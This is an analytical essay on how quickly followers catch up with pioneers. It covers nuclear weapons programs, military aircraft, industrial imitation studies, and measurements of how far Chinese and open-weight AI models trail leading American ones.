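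Britain's program is the best test of the argument, because it had people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and several of them, including Fuchs, wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the Nagasaki bomb. None of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their molds, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. In 1944 planners had imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by early 1952 the weapons work alone employed more than 1,000. The British test came five years after the project began, which was longer than the original bomb had taken.

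Missing skills were only part of the reason. Other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, Britain had less to spend on making plutonium, and the team changed the design because it wanted to insert the core in flight.

A follower still has to supply its own staff and expertise. When Yulii Khariton asked for 70 people for the Soviet nuclear weapons laboratory, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. American officials have said that Pakistan received from China the detailed design of a bomb China had tested in 1966. Pakistani engineers still took several years to master implosion.

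Iraq went further than any other country in trying to buy what it needed to build a nuclear bomb. Western companies sold it vacuum furnaces, a press for making explosive lenses and high-speed cameras for studying implosion. It also obtained computer programs relevant to weapons design. The project began in the mid-1970s but had not produced a bomb by 1991. Inspectors found that it lacked skilled people, and that its designers planned a core so close to a chain reaction that one inspector thought it would be dangerous to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Iraq also faced another obstacle. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium, which left the harder route of enriching uranium.

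MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this mixture of causes weakens their case. Nearly every program had to make its own nuclear material while it designed the weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. They also point out that three of the four countries that followed the United States from fission to hydrogen bombs did so faster, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first bomb.

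Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which the American government tested how much a newcomer could do with published information. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. If a design on paper is that easy to produce, stealing one saves less work than it seems to. But the three did not have to cast any explosive or machine any plutonium, which were the steps that held up the British.

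Help may still save a follower time, even if the follower has to redo much of the work. A program that takes four years with a stolen design might have needed six without it. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary they wrote for a newspaper, Mackenzie and Spinardi stress that the Soviet copy took slightly longer than the American original, but comparing the two countries does not show how much help sped up the Soviet program.

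### Why later nuclear programs took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans compared 17 countries that had firmly decided to get a bomb or, in India's case, a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. He found that countries' first bombs took longer to build as the secrets leaked out, which suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle.

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
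|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Iran's project was the only one still undecided when Hymans wrote. He warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide these projects, but says that other researchers' lists show the same trend. The success rate is better evidence than the 17-year average, which comes from only three countries whose times varied widely: South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29.

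Hymans blames poor management for the delays and failures of later bomb projects. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and technicians to do exacting work for years, and he thinks they do it well only when political leaders respect their professional judgment. Where state institutions are weak, leaders are freer to interfere, and their interference wrecks their own projects. In a later article, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he adds that if technical difficulty had been decisive, the early projects should have been slow and often failed, rather than the later ones.

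One of at least two other explanations is that the later entrants were weaker countries to begin with. The first four projects were American, Soviet, British and French, while later ones included Libya's, Yugoslavia's and Syria's. Many rich industrial countries that could have built a bomb never made a serious attempt. Hymans also thinks the later entrants were weaker, but under this explanation a shortage of engineers and factories would slow a project even if it had an excellent manager. However, China was one of the poorest countries ever to build a bomb, and it needed only nine years.

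The other explanation is that foreign governments began obstructing nuclear weapons programs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, the year Hymans uses as his dividing line. Countries that sold nuclear equipment tightened their export controls over the following years. Some of the precision electrical equipment Iraq ordered for detonators was intercepted, and in 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. A program that has to hide can't recruit and buy as freely as the French one did. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and economic resources, and judges them useful but insufficient explanations. Obstruction still seems to matter more than he allows, because it directly affects a project's access to the equipment and material it needs.

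Ignorance is not the main obstacle in any of these explanations, but the pioneers may still have helped. Pakistan took 18 years with a Chinese design and might have taken longer without one.

### A battleship and a stealth fighter

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to copy the best weapon of the day and argues that weapons have also become harder to copy. If it is right, the pioneer's advantage may be growing. As The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) observed, this contradicts a long-standing belief that the advantage is shrinking.

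| | Germany and the British battleship *Dreadnought* | China and the American F-22 fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Access to the pioneer's technology | Limited, and the navy ignored early intelligence | About 50 terabytes of stolen data, the wreck of an older American stealth aircraft, and purchases from other countries |
| Result | Equal or better ships within three to five years | The J-20, in service in 2017 after about 20 years' work, and still inferior |

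At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit their targets, which suggests that the two fleets were about equal technically. Germany had caught up partly by using industries it already had, such as strong chemical companies and Krupp's steelmaking.

A follower has fewer such shortcuts when copying a modern fighter. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while one of the 2010s has about 300,000. The F-22 runs on 1.7 million lines of software. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Ordinary factories do not work to that standard, and much of the knowledge is spread across thousands of engineers who each know a small part. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015 and still could not make the one it wanted for the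 J-20.

Gilli and Gilli also describe a simpler case. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how to make the very quiet propellers of American submarines, but the Soviets could not use this information without computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any they had.

Even the pioneer can lose the ability to make its own product. The United States stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and six years later an Air Force study found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of the original 194 aircraft. Some of that money would presumably go to tools and suppliers rather than to relearning forgotten skills, but a rival would have to pay for tools and suppliers too.

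*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) reports an objection from the political scientist Robert Farley that China trails the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. That would be surprising if stolen designs were nearly worthless, though China also spent more than most countries could. The development time is also weaker evidence against the value of copying than it looks. The F-22 took about 20 years, and China produced an inferior but flyable stealth fighter in about the same time, having started with experience of Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China could have saved many years by copying the Americans and still be behind them. The evidence ends in early 2019, so it leaves out any problems Chinese engineers have fixed since.

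Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars whom Gilli and Gilli criticize, had warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh debated this with them in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). AI is closer to the technology Horowitz had in mind. Its methods are software, many of its researchers publish, and anyone can rent time on a computer. Computer hardware is the obvious thing that a follower cannot copy.

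### Ten times less compute

Epoch AI argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that copying probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. A technique that both companies can use doesn't narrow that gap, so the follower needs gains that the leader doesn't share.

A follower is unlikely to get what it lacks by inventing better methods. Companies with little compute have a strong reason to be efficient, and DeepSeek has developed important techniques. But testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some methods also save more compute at larger scale, which favors the leader. Leaders can also pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

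Copying the leader's methods helps more, but it takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also don't understand new models perfectly. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy the leader's methods. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. The remaining option, distillation, probably narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

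Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is thin and does not rule out that another breakthrough as big as reasoning models could let a poorer company catch up.

How much a compute gap matters depends partly on what people want from a model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that if a measure has a ceiling, such as a test score of 100 percent, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, because better chips and methods move both toward the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the developer on a fixed budget catches up only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute.

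Under their approximations, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors. If the leader gets 99 percent of steps right, the follower gets 98.6 percent, and few users would notice the difference. But on a job of 100 steps that must all go right, the leader succeeds 37 percent of the time and the follower 24 percent.

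The United States has tried to maintain the gap by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have got around this by smuggling in chips and renting others abroad. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centers while China struggles to expand its own chip production. It is less sure about the longer run.

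Losing rented chips would slow a Chinese company down even if it could still copy the leader's methods. Suppose it does half its computing on rented chips abroad and then loses them. A training run that would have taken three months now takes six, and the company's experiments slow down too.

Distilled answers could shorten the run, but a company that was already distilling would have had that saving before it lost the chips.

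### The bottleneck rule

As with Fuchs's drawings and the Soviet plutonium, a channel speeds up a follower only if it relaxes the constraint that sets the follower's pace. Suppose a project needs three years of design and five years of plant construction, and the two go on at the same time:

finish = start + max(design time, construction time)

| Help from the pioneer | Design | Construction | Project takes | Time saved |
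|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years | |
| Saves two years of design | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years | 0 |
| Saves one year of construction | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year |
| Saves three years of construction | 3 years | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Saves both two years of design and three of construction | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |

A stolen design that saves no time by itself can save time once something else has shortened construction, as the last two rows show. Design is then the bottleneck, so cutting the same two years from it brings the finish forward by another year.

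The result depends on design and construction happening at the same time. If the builders can't start until the designers have finished, the project takes eight years, and saving two years of design saves two years overall. Real projects fall somewhere in between. A country can mine uranium before it has a bomb design, but it can't sensibly build a factory for parts it hasn't chosen yet.

The start date matters even more. If a government won't fund a weapon until it has seen one work, a demonstration that persuades it two years sooner brings the finish forward by two years, however long the plant takes to build. Hiroshima could therefore have sped up the Soviet bomb even if none of Fuchs's drawings could be used until the Soviets had plutonium.

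In AI the design and the plant are harder to separate, because a better method reduces the compute a model needs. A company short of chips therefore still gains from the leader's methods. If it got the chips it lacked, its pace would depend more on how well it used them, and the skills and methods that now save it some compute could decide whether it caught up.

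## Measuring catch-up in industry and nuclear weapons

A few cases of bombs and fighter aircraft can show that followers saved time, but not how long catching up normally takes. Economists have studied how quickly and cheaply rivals copy hundreds of ordinary products, from soap to computers. These studies measure how long rivals took to catch up, but not how much the pioneer's success sped them up, because they observe only what happened after that success.

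### Four measures and a spreadsheet

Researchers use four main measures:

- Time to first entry runs from the pioneer's launch to the first competing product.
- Time to equal performance runs to the first competing product that is as good.
- Relative imitation cost is what the follower spends divided by what the pioneer spent.
- Leakage time is how long rivals take to learn what the pioneer is doing or how its product works.

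These measures can differ widely for the same product. Software Arts launched VisiCalc, the first user-friendly spreadsheet program, in May 1979. According to Poletti, Engelland and Ling in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, SuperCalc followed nine months later and Microsoft's Multiplan after 30 months. They consider both superior to VisiCalc, so by their judgment the first rival took only nine months to match it. But computer makers were already selling VisiCalc with their machines, and neither rival displaced it. Lotus 1-2-3, which added graphics and a database, came out 44 months after VisiCalc and soon overtook it.

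VisiCalc's lead therefore lasted either nine months or almost four years. Poletti and colleagues regard Lotus 1-2-3 as a new kind of product, which would make Lotus the pioneer and mean measuring a new lead from its release. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) lists this as a general ambiguity in such research, since a company can be first with a technology, a product or a market, and researchers can define the market broadly or narrowly. For weapons, technical performance matters more than sales, because a country with a working bomb doesn't need to win over the pioneer's customers.

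### The shrinking wait for a first rival

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) examined 46 major product innovations in the United States. For products introduced around 1900, the first competitor entered the market an average of almost 33 years after the pioneer. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years.

Agarwal and Gort attribute the change mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the pioneer's cost advantage, and partly to the growth of markets. Only the first explanation implies that rivals were getting more help, since a bigger market attracts competitors even if they learn nothing from the pioneer.

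Poletti and colleagues criticize the sample as small and made up of products that had turned out to be important. Its dates came from an annual directory, so they were accurate only to the nearest year. For their own study, Poletti and colleagues reviewed new-product announcements in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004, kept the 630 products that all three researchers considered new to the world, and searched for imitators. The first imitator appeared after 321 days on average, with the average falling from 377 days in 1985 to 171 in 2004.

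The two studies disagree about the mid-1980s, where their periods meet. Poletti and colleagues found an average wait of just over one year for products announced in 1985 and 1986, less than a third of Agarwal and Gort's last figure. They suspect that the choice of products explains the difference. If they are right, that choice affected the measured wait more than twenty years of historical change did. Agarwal and Gort included patented drugs but no food, drinks or household cleaners, while Poletti and colleagues excluded drugs and cars because publicity before launch made the dates unreliable.

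Poletti and colleagues also conclude that lead times kept shrinking at the old rate, because their estimated decline of 0.031 a year is close to Agarwal and Gort's 0.029, but the two numbers seem to be in different units. The older figure must be proportional, about 3 percent a year, because a decline of 0.029 years per year would have taken less than three years off the original 33 by the 1980s. The newer figure is in years and means that the wait shrank by about 11 days annually, or roughly 4 percent a year for this sample.

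### What it costs to copy

In the best-known estimate, imitators spent on average 65 percent as much as the innovator to bring a product to market, and took 70 percent as long. The estimate comes from a 1981 study by Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, which Mansfield (1984) summarizes in *R&D and Innovation*. The study covered 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. The costs include plant and equipment, as well as starting up manufacturing and marketing. The imitator's time runs from the start of its own applied research to the launch.

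The cost ratio varied widely around these averages. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that it was below 40 percent or above 90 percent for about half the products. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that was not in its patents. Fourteen of the products had no imitator yet, so the researchers used the innovator's estimate for those. Mansfield considered these estimates reliable, though a company may overestimate how hard its own product is to copy.

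A follower that takes 70 percent as long as the pioneer may have saved more or less than 30 percent of the time it would have needed alone. Suppose the pioneer needs five years and the follower three and a half. If the follower would have needed eight years alone because it is less skilled, the pioneer's work saved it four and a half years. If it would have needed only four, the pioneer's work saved it six months.

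Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). They asked how much it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation, as a share of the competitor's research and development costs, and how long it would take. The table shows the most common answers across industries for new products.

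| Kind of new product | Cost of duplicating | Time to duplicate | Industries where duplicating costs over 75% or is not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years | 105 of 127 |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 51 of 127 |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 43 of 127 |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months | 20 of 127 |

The two-thirds figure may therefore be too low for an atomic bomb or a leading AI model, which are major innovations. Levin and colleagues also found several industries, including guided missiles, where duplication was very expensive even though patents gave little protection. They presume that such products are too complex to take apart and copy cheaply. Managers typically thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

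The survey also asked how firms learn about a rival's technology. On average, managers rated independent research as the most effective way, ahead of licensing the technology, taking the product apart, hiring the rival's staff or reading its publications. This makes it hard to separate a firm's own research from the pioneer's help, because a laboratory that could have made the discovery alone is also best able to understand what the pioneer did.

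All these answers are opinions. Managers in the same industry disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant, though they agreed more about time.

### How fast information leaks

An imitator that needs three and a half years of work will trail the pioneer by three and a half years if it starts on the day of the pioneer's launch. If it hears about the project and starts two years before the launch, it will trail by only a year and a half.

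Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked. So if a project takes three years from decision to launch, rivals typically know about it by the halfway point.

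Another way to measure leakage is to time how long firms take to cite one another's work. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that the average lag between the same firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, probably because firms may know about an idea for years before they use and cite it. The faster spread of science fits the view that publication helps followers, though scientists may also be quicker to cite.

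Leakage can be fast while catch-up is slow. The British MAUD report reached Moscow almost eight years before the first Soviet test.

### Late starts and slow work

The dates of the first fission tests are well established, but when each country began its program is a matter of judgment, as R Documentation's *nuclearWeaponStates* notes. Its dataset starts the American program in January 1942, when the government formally authorized it, three months after Roosevelt approved work on a bomb. The table gives alternative start dates where they make a large difference.

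| Country | First fission test | Lag behind the United States | Start of its own program | Length of its own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | | October 1941 | 3 years 9 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | August 1945, or September 1942 | 4 years, or 6 years 11 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months | 1947, or August 1945 | About 5 years, or 7 years 2 months |
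| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months | Late 1954 | About 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months | About 1955 | About 9 years |

A follower can trail the pioneer because it started later, because it worked more slowly, or both:

Lag = (follower's start − pioneer's start) + (follower's duration − pioneer's duration)

If the Soviet program began with Stalin's decree of August 1945, it started three years and ten months after the American one and took three months longer. If it began with his directive of September 1942, it started only 11 months later and took three years and two months longer. The total lag is the same either way, but the choice of start date affects how it is explained. The later date gives more weight to Hiroshima, which prompted the decree. With the earlier date, the German invasion and the shortage of uranium explain more of the delay.

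The start of Britain's program is harder to date. According to a timeline by London Bubble (2018), a theater company, Prime Minister Clement Attlee set up a secret committee on August 29, 1945, to examine whether Britain could develop its own bomb. The weapons project began about two years later. But Britain had first decided to build a bomb in 1941, before it merged its work with the American project. Its program took 11 years if counted from that decision.

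For France and China, most of the lag was a late start. France began its secret preparations about 13 years after the United States and took only a year and a half longer to reach a test. China's lag was almost five times the Soviet Union's, but its program was only a little over twice as long as the Soviet one, counting from Stalin's decree. (Programs that began after 1970 took much longer on average.)

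The date when a country becomes a nuclear weapon state is also open to dispute. Hymans, in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, explains that analysts traditionally used the first nuclear test but have increasingly turned to the date when a country has accumulated a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. South Africa built several bombs without openly testing one, so it never became a nuclear weapon state by the traditional measure. The newer measure can count a country too early, because a country can have the material long before it has a weapon.

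### Failures, poor copies and multiple teachers

Data on catch-up usually leave out the rivals that never caught up. Suppose five rivals start work, three of them succeed after four, six and eight years, and the other two never do. The successful rivals took six years on average, but the median for all five is eight years, and a rival chosen at random has a 40 percent chance of never succeeding.

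In the study by Poletti and colleagues, only 423 of the 630 products drew an imitator, so the average of 321 days excludes the other third. The longest wait they recorded was 625 days, which seems short for a study covering 20 years. The search may have missed some slow imitators, making their pioneers appear to have had no rival. If the search stopped in 2004, products announced near the end also had less time to draw an imitator. That could exaggerate the fall in the average wait in the last year or two, but the average had already been below a year since 1993.

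The nuclear table has less of this problem, because every early project on Hymans's list succeeded. But that list leaves out Germany's wartime project, and including it would make early followers look less successful.

Measuring catch-up by entry date also counts a poor copy as equal to a good one. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, whereas the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15. By this measure, North Korea had still caught up with the America of 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a near copy of the Nagasaki bomb, so the Soviet Union's entry date and its date of equal performance are almost the same.

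Later followers can learn from more than one predecessor. In the *Wall Street Journal* sample, the second company entered an average of 321 days after the first, and the third entered an average of 115 days after the second. Poletti and colleagues had expected this shorter gap, because the third company can watch two launches and save time in planning its own. Selection also contributes to the shorter average gap, because only 158 products drew a second imitator, and these were probably the most attractive or the easiest to copy.

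Open Nuclear Network (2026) sees a similar "late-mover advantage" in North Korea's weapons program. In six tests over eleven years, the country went from early implosion devices to what it claimed was a thermonuclear weapon. Britain, France and China had also tested in a targeted way, while the United States and the Soviet Union ran long exploratory series. But North Korea had needed 29 years to get its first bomb, by Hymans's count. This slow start, followed by improvement in few tests, fits the idea that foreign experience helps more with design than with building an industry.

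When a follower has several predecessors, its lag behind the pioneer does not show how much the pioneer helped it. Before China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, four other countries had tested theirs, and one of them, the Soviet Union, had given China's program technical assistance in the 1950s. China's 19-year lag behind the United States reflects that assistance as well as anything China learned from the Americans. The American bomb had probably sped up the Soviet program, so some of the Soviet help was an indirect effect of the American success, but the test dates cannot show how much.

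## Measuring how far AI followers trail

Economists often use the date of the first competing product to measure how quickly rivals follow, because equal performance is hard to judge. AI models are easier to compare. Developers release new ones every few weeks, and outside groups give them the same tests, so researchers can time how long a follower takes to reach a leader's score. Their estimates still range from about two months to about ten, partly because researchers measure the lag in different ways.

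### Counting months and counting points

To measure a lag, researchers take a follower's model, find the earliest leading model with the same score, and count the months between the two releases. If a follower's model released in June scores 60 percent on a test, and the first leading model to score 60 percent was released in January, the lag is five months.

Researchers can measure how far a follower trails by how many months it takes to match the leader's score, or by the difference in points between each side's best model on the same day. Suppose a follower reaches 60 percent on a test in June, five months after the leader did. If the leader has reached 75 percent by then, the gap is 15 points. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the leader starts improving faster, a follower that stays five months behind falls further behind in points. When both sides get close to 100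 percent, the gap in points shrinks even if the five-month lag remains.

Headlines about China usually rely on same-day gaps. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent. These percentages alone don't show whether Chinese developers are catching up sooner than they used to.

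### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests

Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. To follow the leaders for longer, Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each test b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

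score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

They estimate the capability of OpenAI's o1 at 2.28 and of GPT-5 at 2.65. The table shows the formula's predictions for both models on three hypothetical tests, each with a slope of 4.

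| Test | Difficulty | o1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 2.0 | 75% | 93% |
| Hard | 3.5 | 0.8% | 3% |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but only the medium test shows it clearly. Someone using the easy test would conclude that o1 had nearly caught up.

In practice, nobody knows the models' capabilities or the tests' difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version also uses Bayesian statistics to account for uncertainty in the results.

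Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty score would not change how well the scores fit the data, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI chose its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can measure everything a model can do. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's did the reverse. A follower that concentrates on programming will therefore look closer to the leaders if the index includes many programming tests.

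Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results. In October 2025 its table had OpenAI's o3 about nine points ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which came out that July. By May 2026 the gap between the same two models was under seven points.

### The estimates so far

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average since January 2023. In a May 2026 update, it put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index.

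Epoch AI's comparison of countries found a longer lag. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. This comparison overlaps with the one between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

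The American and British governments now run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this in the United States. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's results also allow a comparison with GPT-5.5, which came out the day before DeepSeek V4 Pro. They imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

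CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in finding and exploiting security flaws.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The lag depended on the kind of task. On short exercises that test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker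 evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short exercises.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes two newer results. The table puts them next to the earlier ones.

| Date | Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| December 2025 (end of data) | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
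| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
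| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |

Another cyber estimate is roughly similar to these. The research group Lyptus found that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests, so the last row does not necessarily mean that the cyber lag has grown since July. But there is some reason to expect it to grow. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever recorded, and the institute warned that its July result did not show whether open models would soon repeat them. The lag will lengthen until open models make similar jumps.

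The most recent figure for China is a forecast. On November 27, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, problems with Chinese-made chips and the crackdown on distillation.

The leading companies are much closer to one another. GPT-4 led on Epoch AI's scores for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then the median lead has been about seven weeks. Many of these leads were within the scores' uncertainty, so the leading companies may have been level for much of that time.

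### What counts as equal

Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly researchers define a match. Leaders' scores rise in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leaders' scores. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6 was eight and a half months behind if GPT-5 counts as the match, and five months behind if Gemini 3 Pro does.

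In May 2026, Epoch AI used a lenient rule to decide when an open model had caught up. It recalculated the index many times on random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule gives the four-month lag. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score would have given a lag of six months.

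Even six months may be an underestimate. The average gap of 8 points was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If the leaders' pace over that period is a guide, open models were at least seven months behind.

When comparing countries, Epoch AI counted two models as equal if they were within one point of each other. This difference in rules could partly explain why the lag was three months for open models but seven months for Chinese ones. The lags also differ because the best open-weight models of 2023 and early 2024 were often American, such as Meta's Llama series.

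The estimated lag also depends on whether it is averaged over time. CAISI and UK AISI compare release dates, but Epoch AI measures the lag every day. It takes the best follower available that day and counts back to the last day on which the leading model was no better. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases an improved model. If a follower releases a new model every three months, and each is four months behind at release, the lag climbs from four months to seven before the next release and averages five and a half.

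All these methods measure past leads, because a model's lead can't be timed until a follower has equaled it. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. According to Epoch AI's later scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. A lag measured today is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current level of ability, and the newest leading models could stay ahead for a shorter or longer time.

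### Leaked answers and favorite tests

Public tests tend to make followers look more capable than they are. The test questions and answers are on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on the tests that customers and journalists look at. Both raise the model's score by more than they raise its ability at other work.

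On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a lag of eight months. It had committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, and some of those tests were not public.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
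| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Security exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

Across 17 tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

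Leaked answers are only one possible reason for the pattern in CAISI's table. On the mathematics and science tests, every model is close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show. The private tests are also harder. The security exercises are public, yet DeepSeek's model did worst of all on them, which suggests that difficulty matters as well as secrecy.

Private tests can also be unfair to open models. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often have a third party run the model instead of the developer, and the third party may run it badly. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek's model on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's reported scores.

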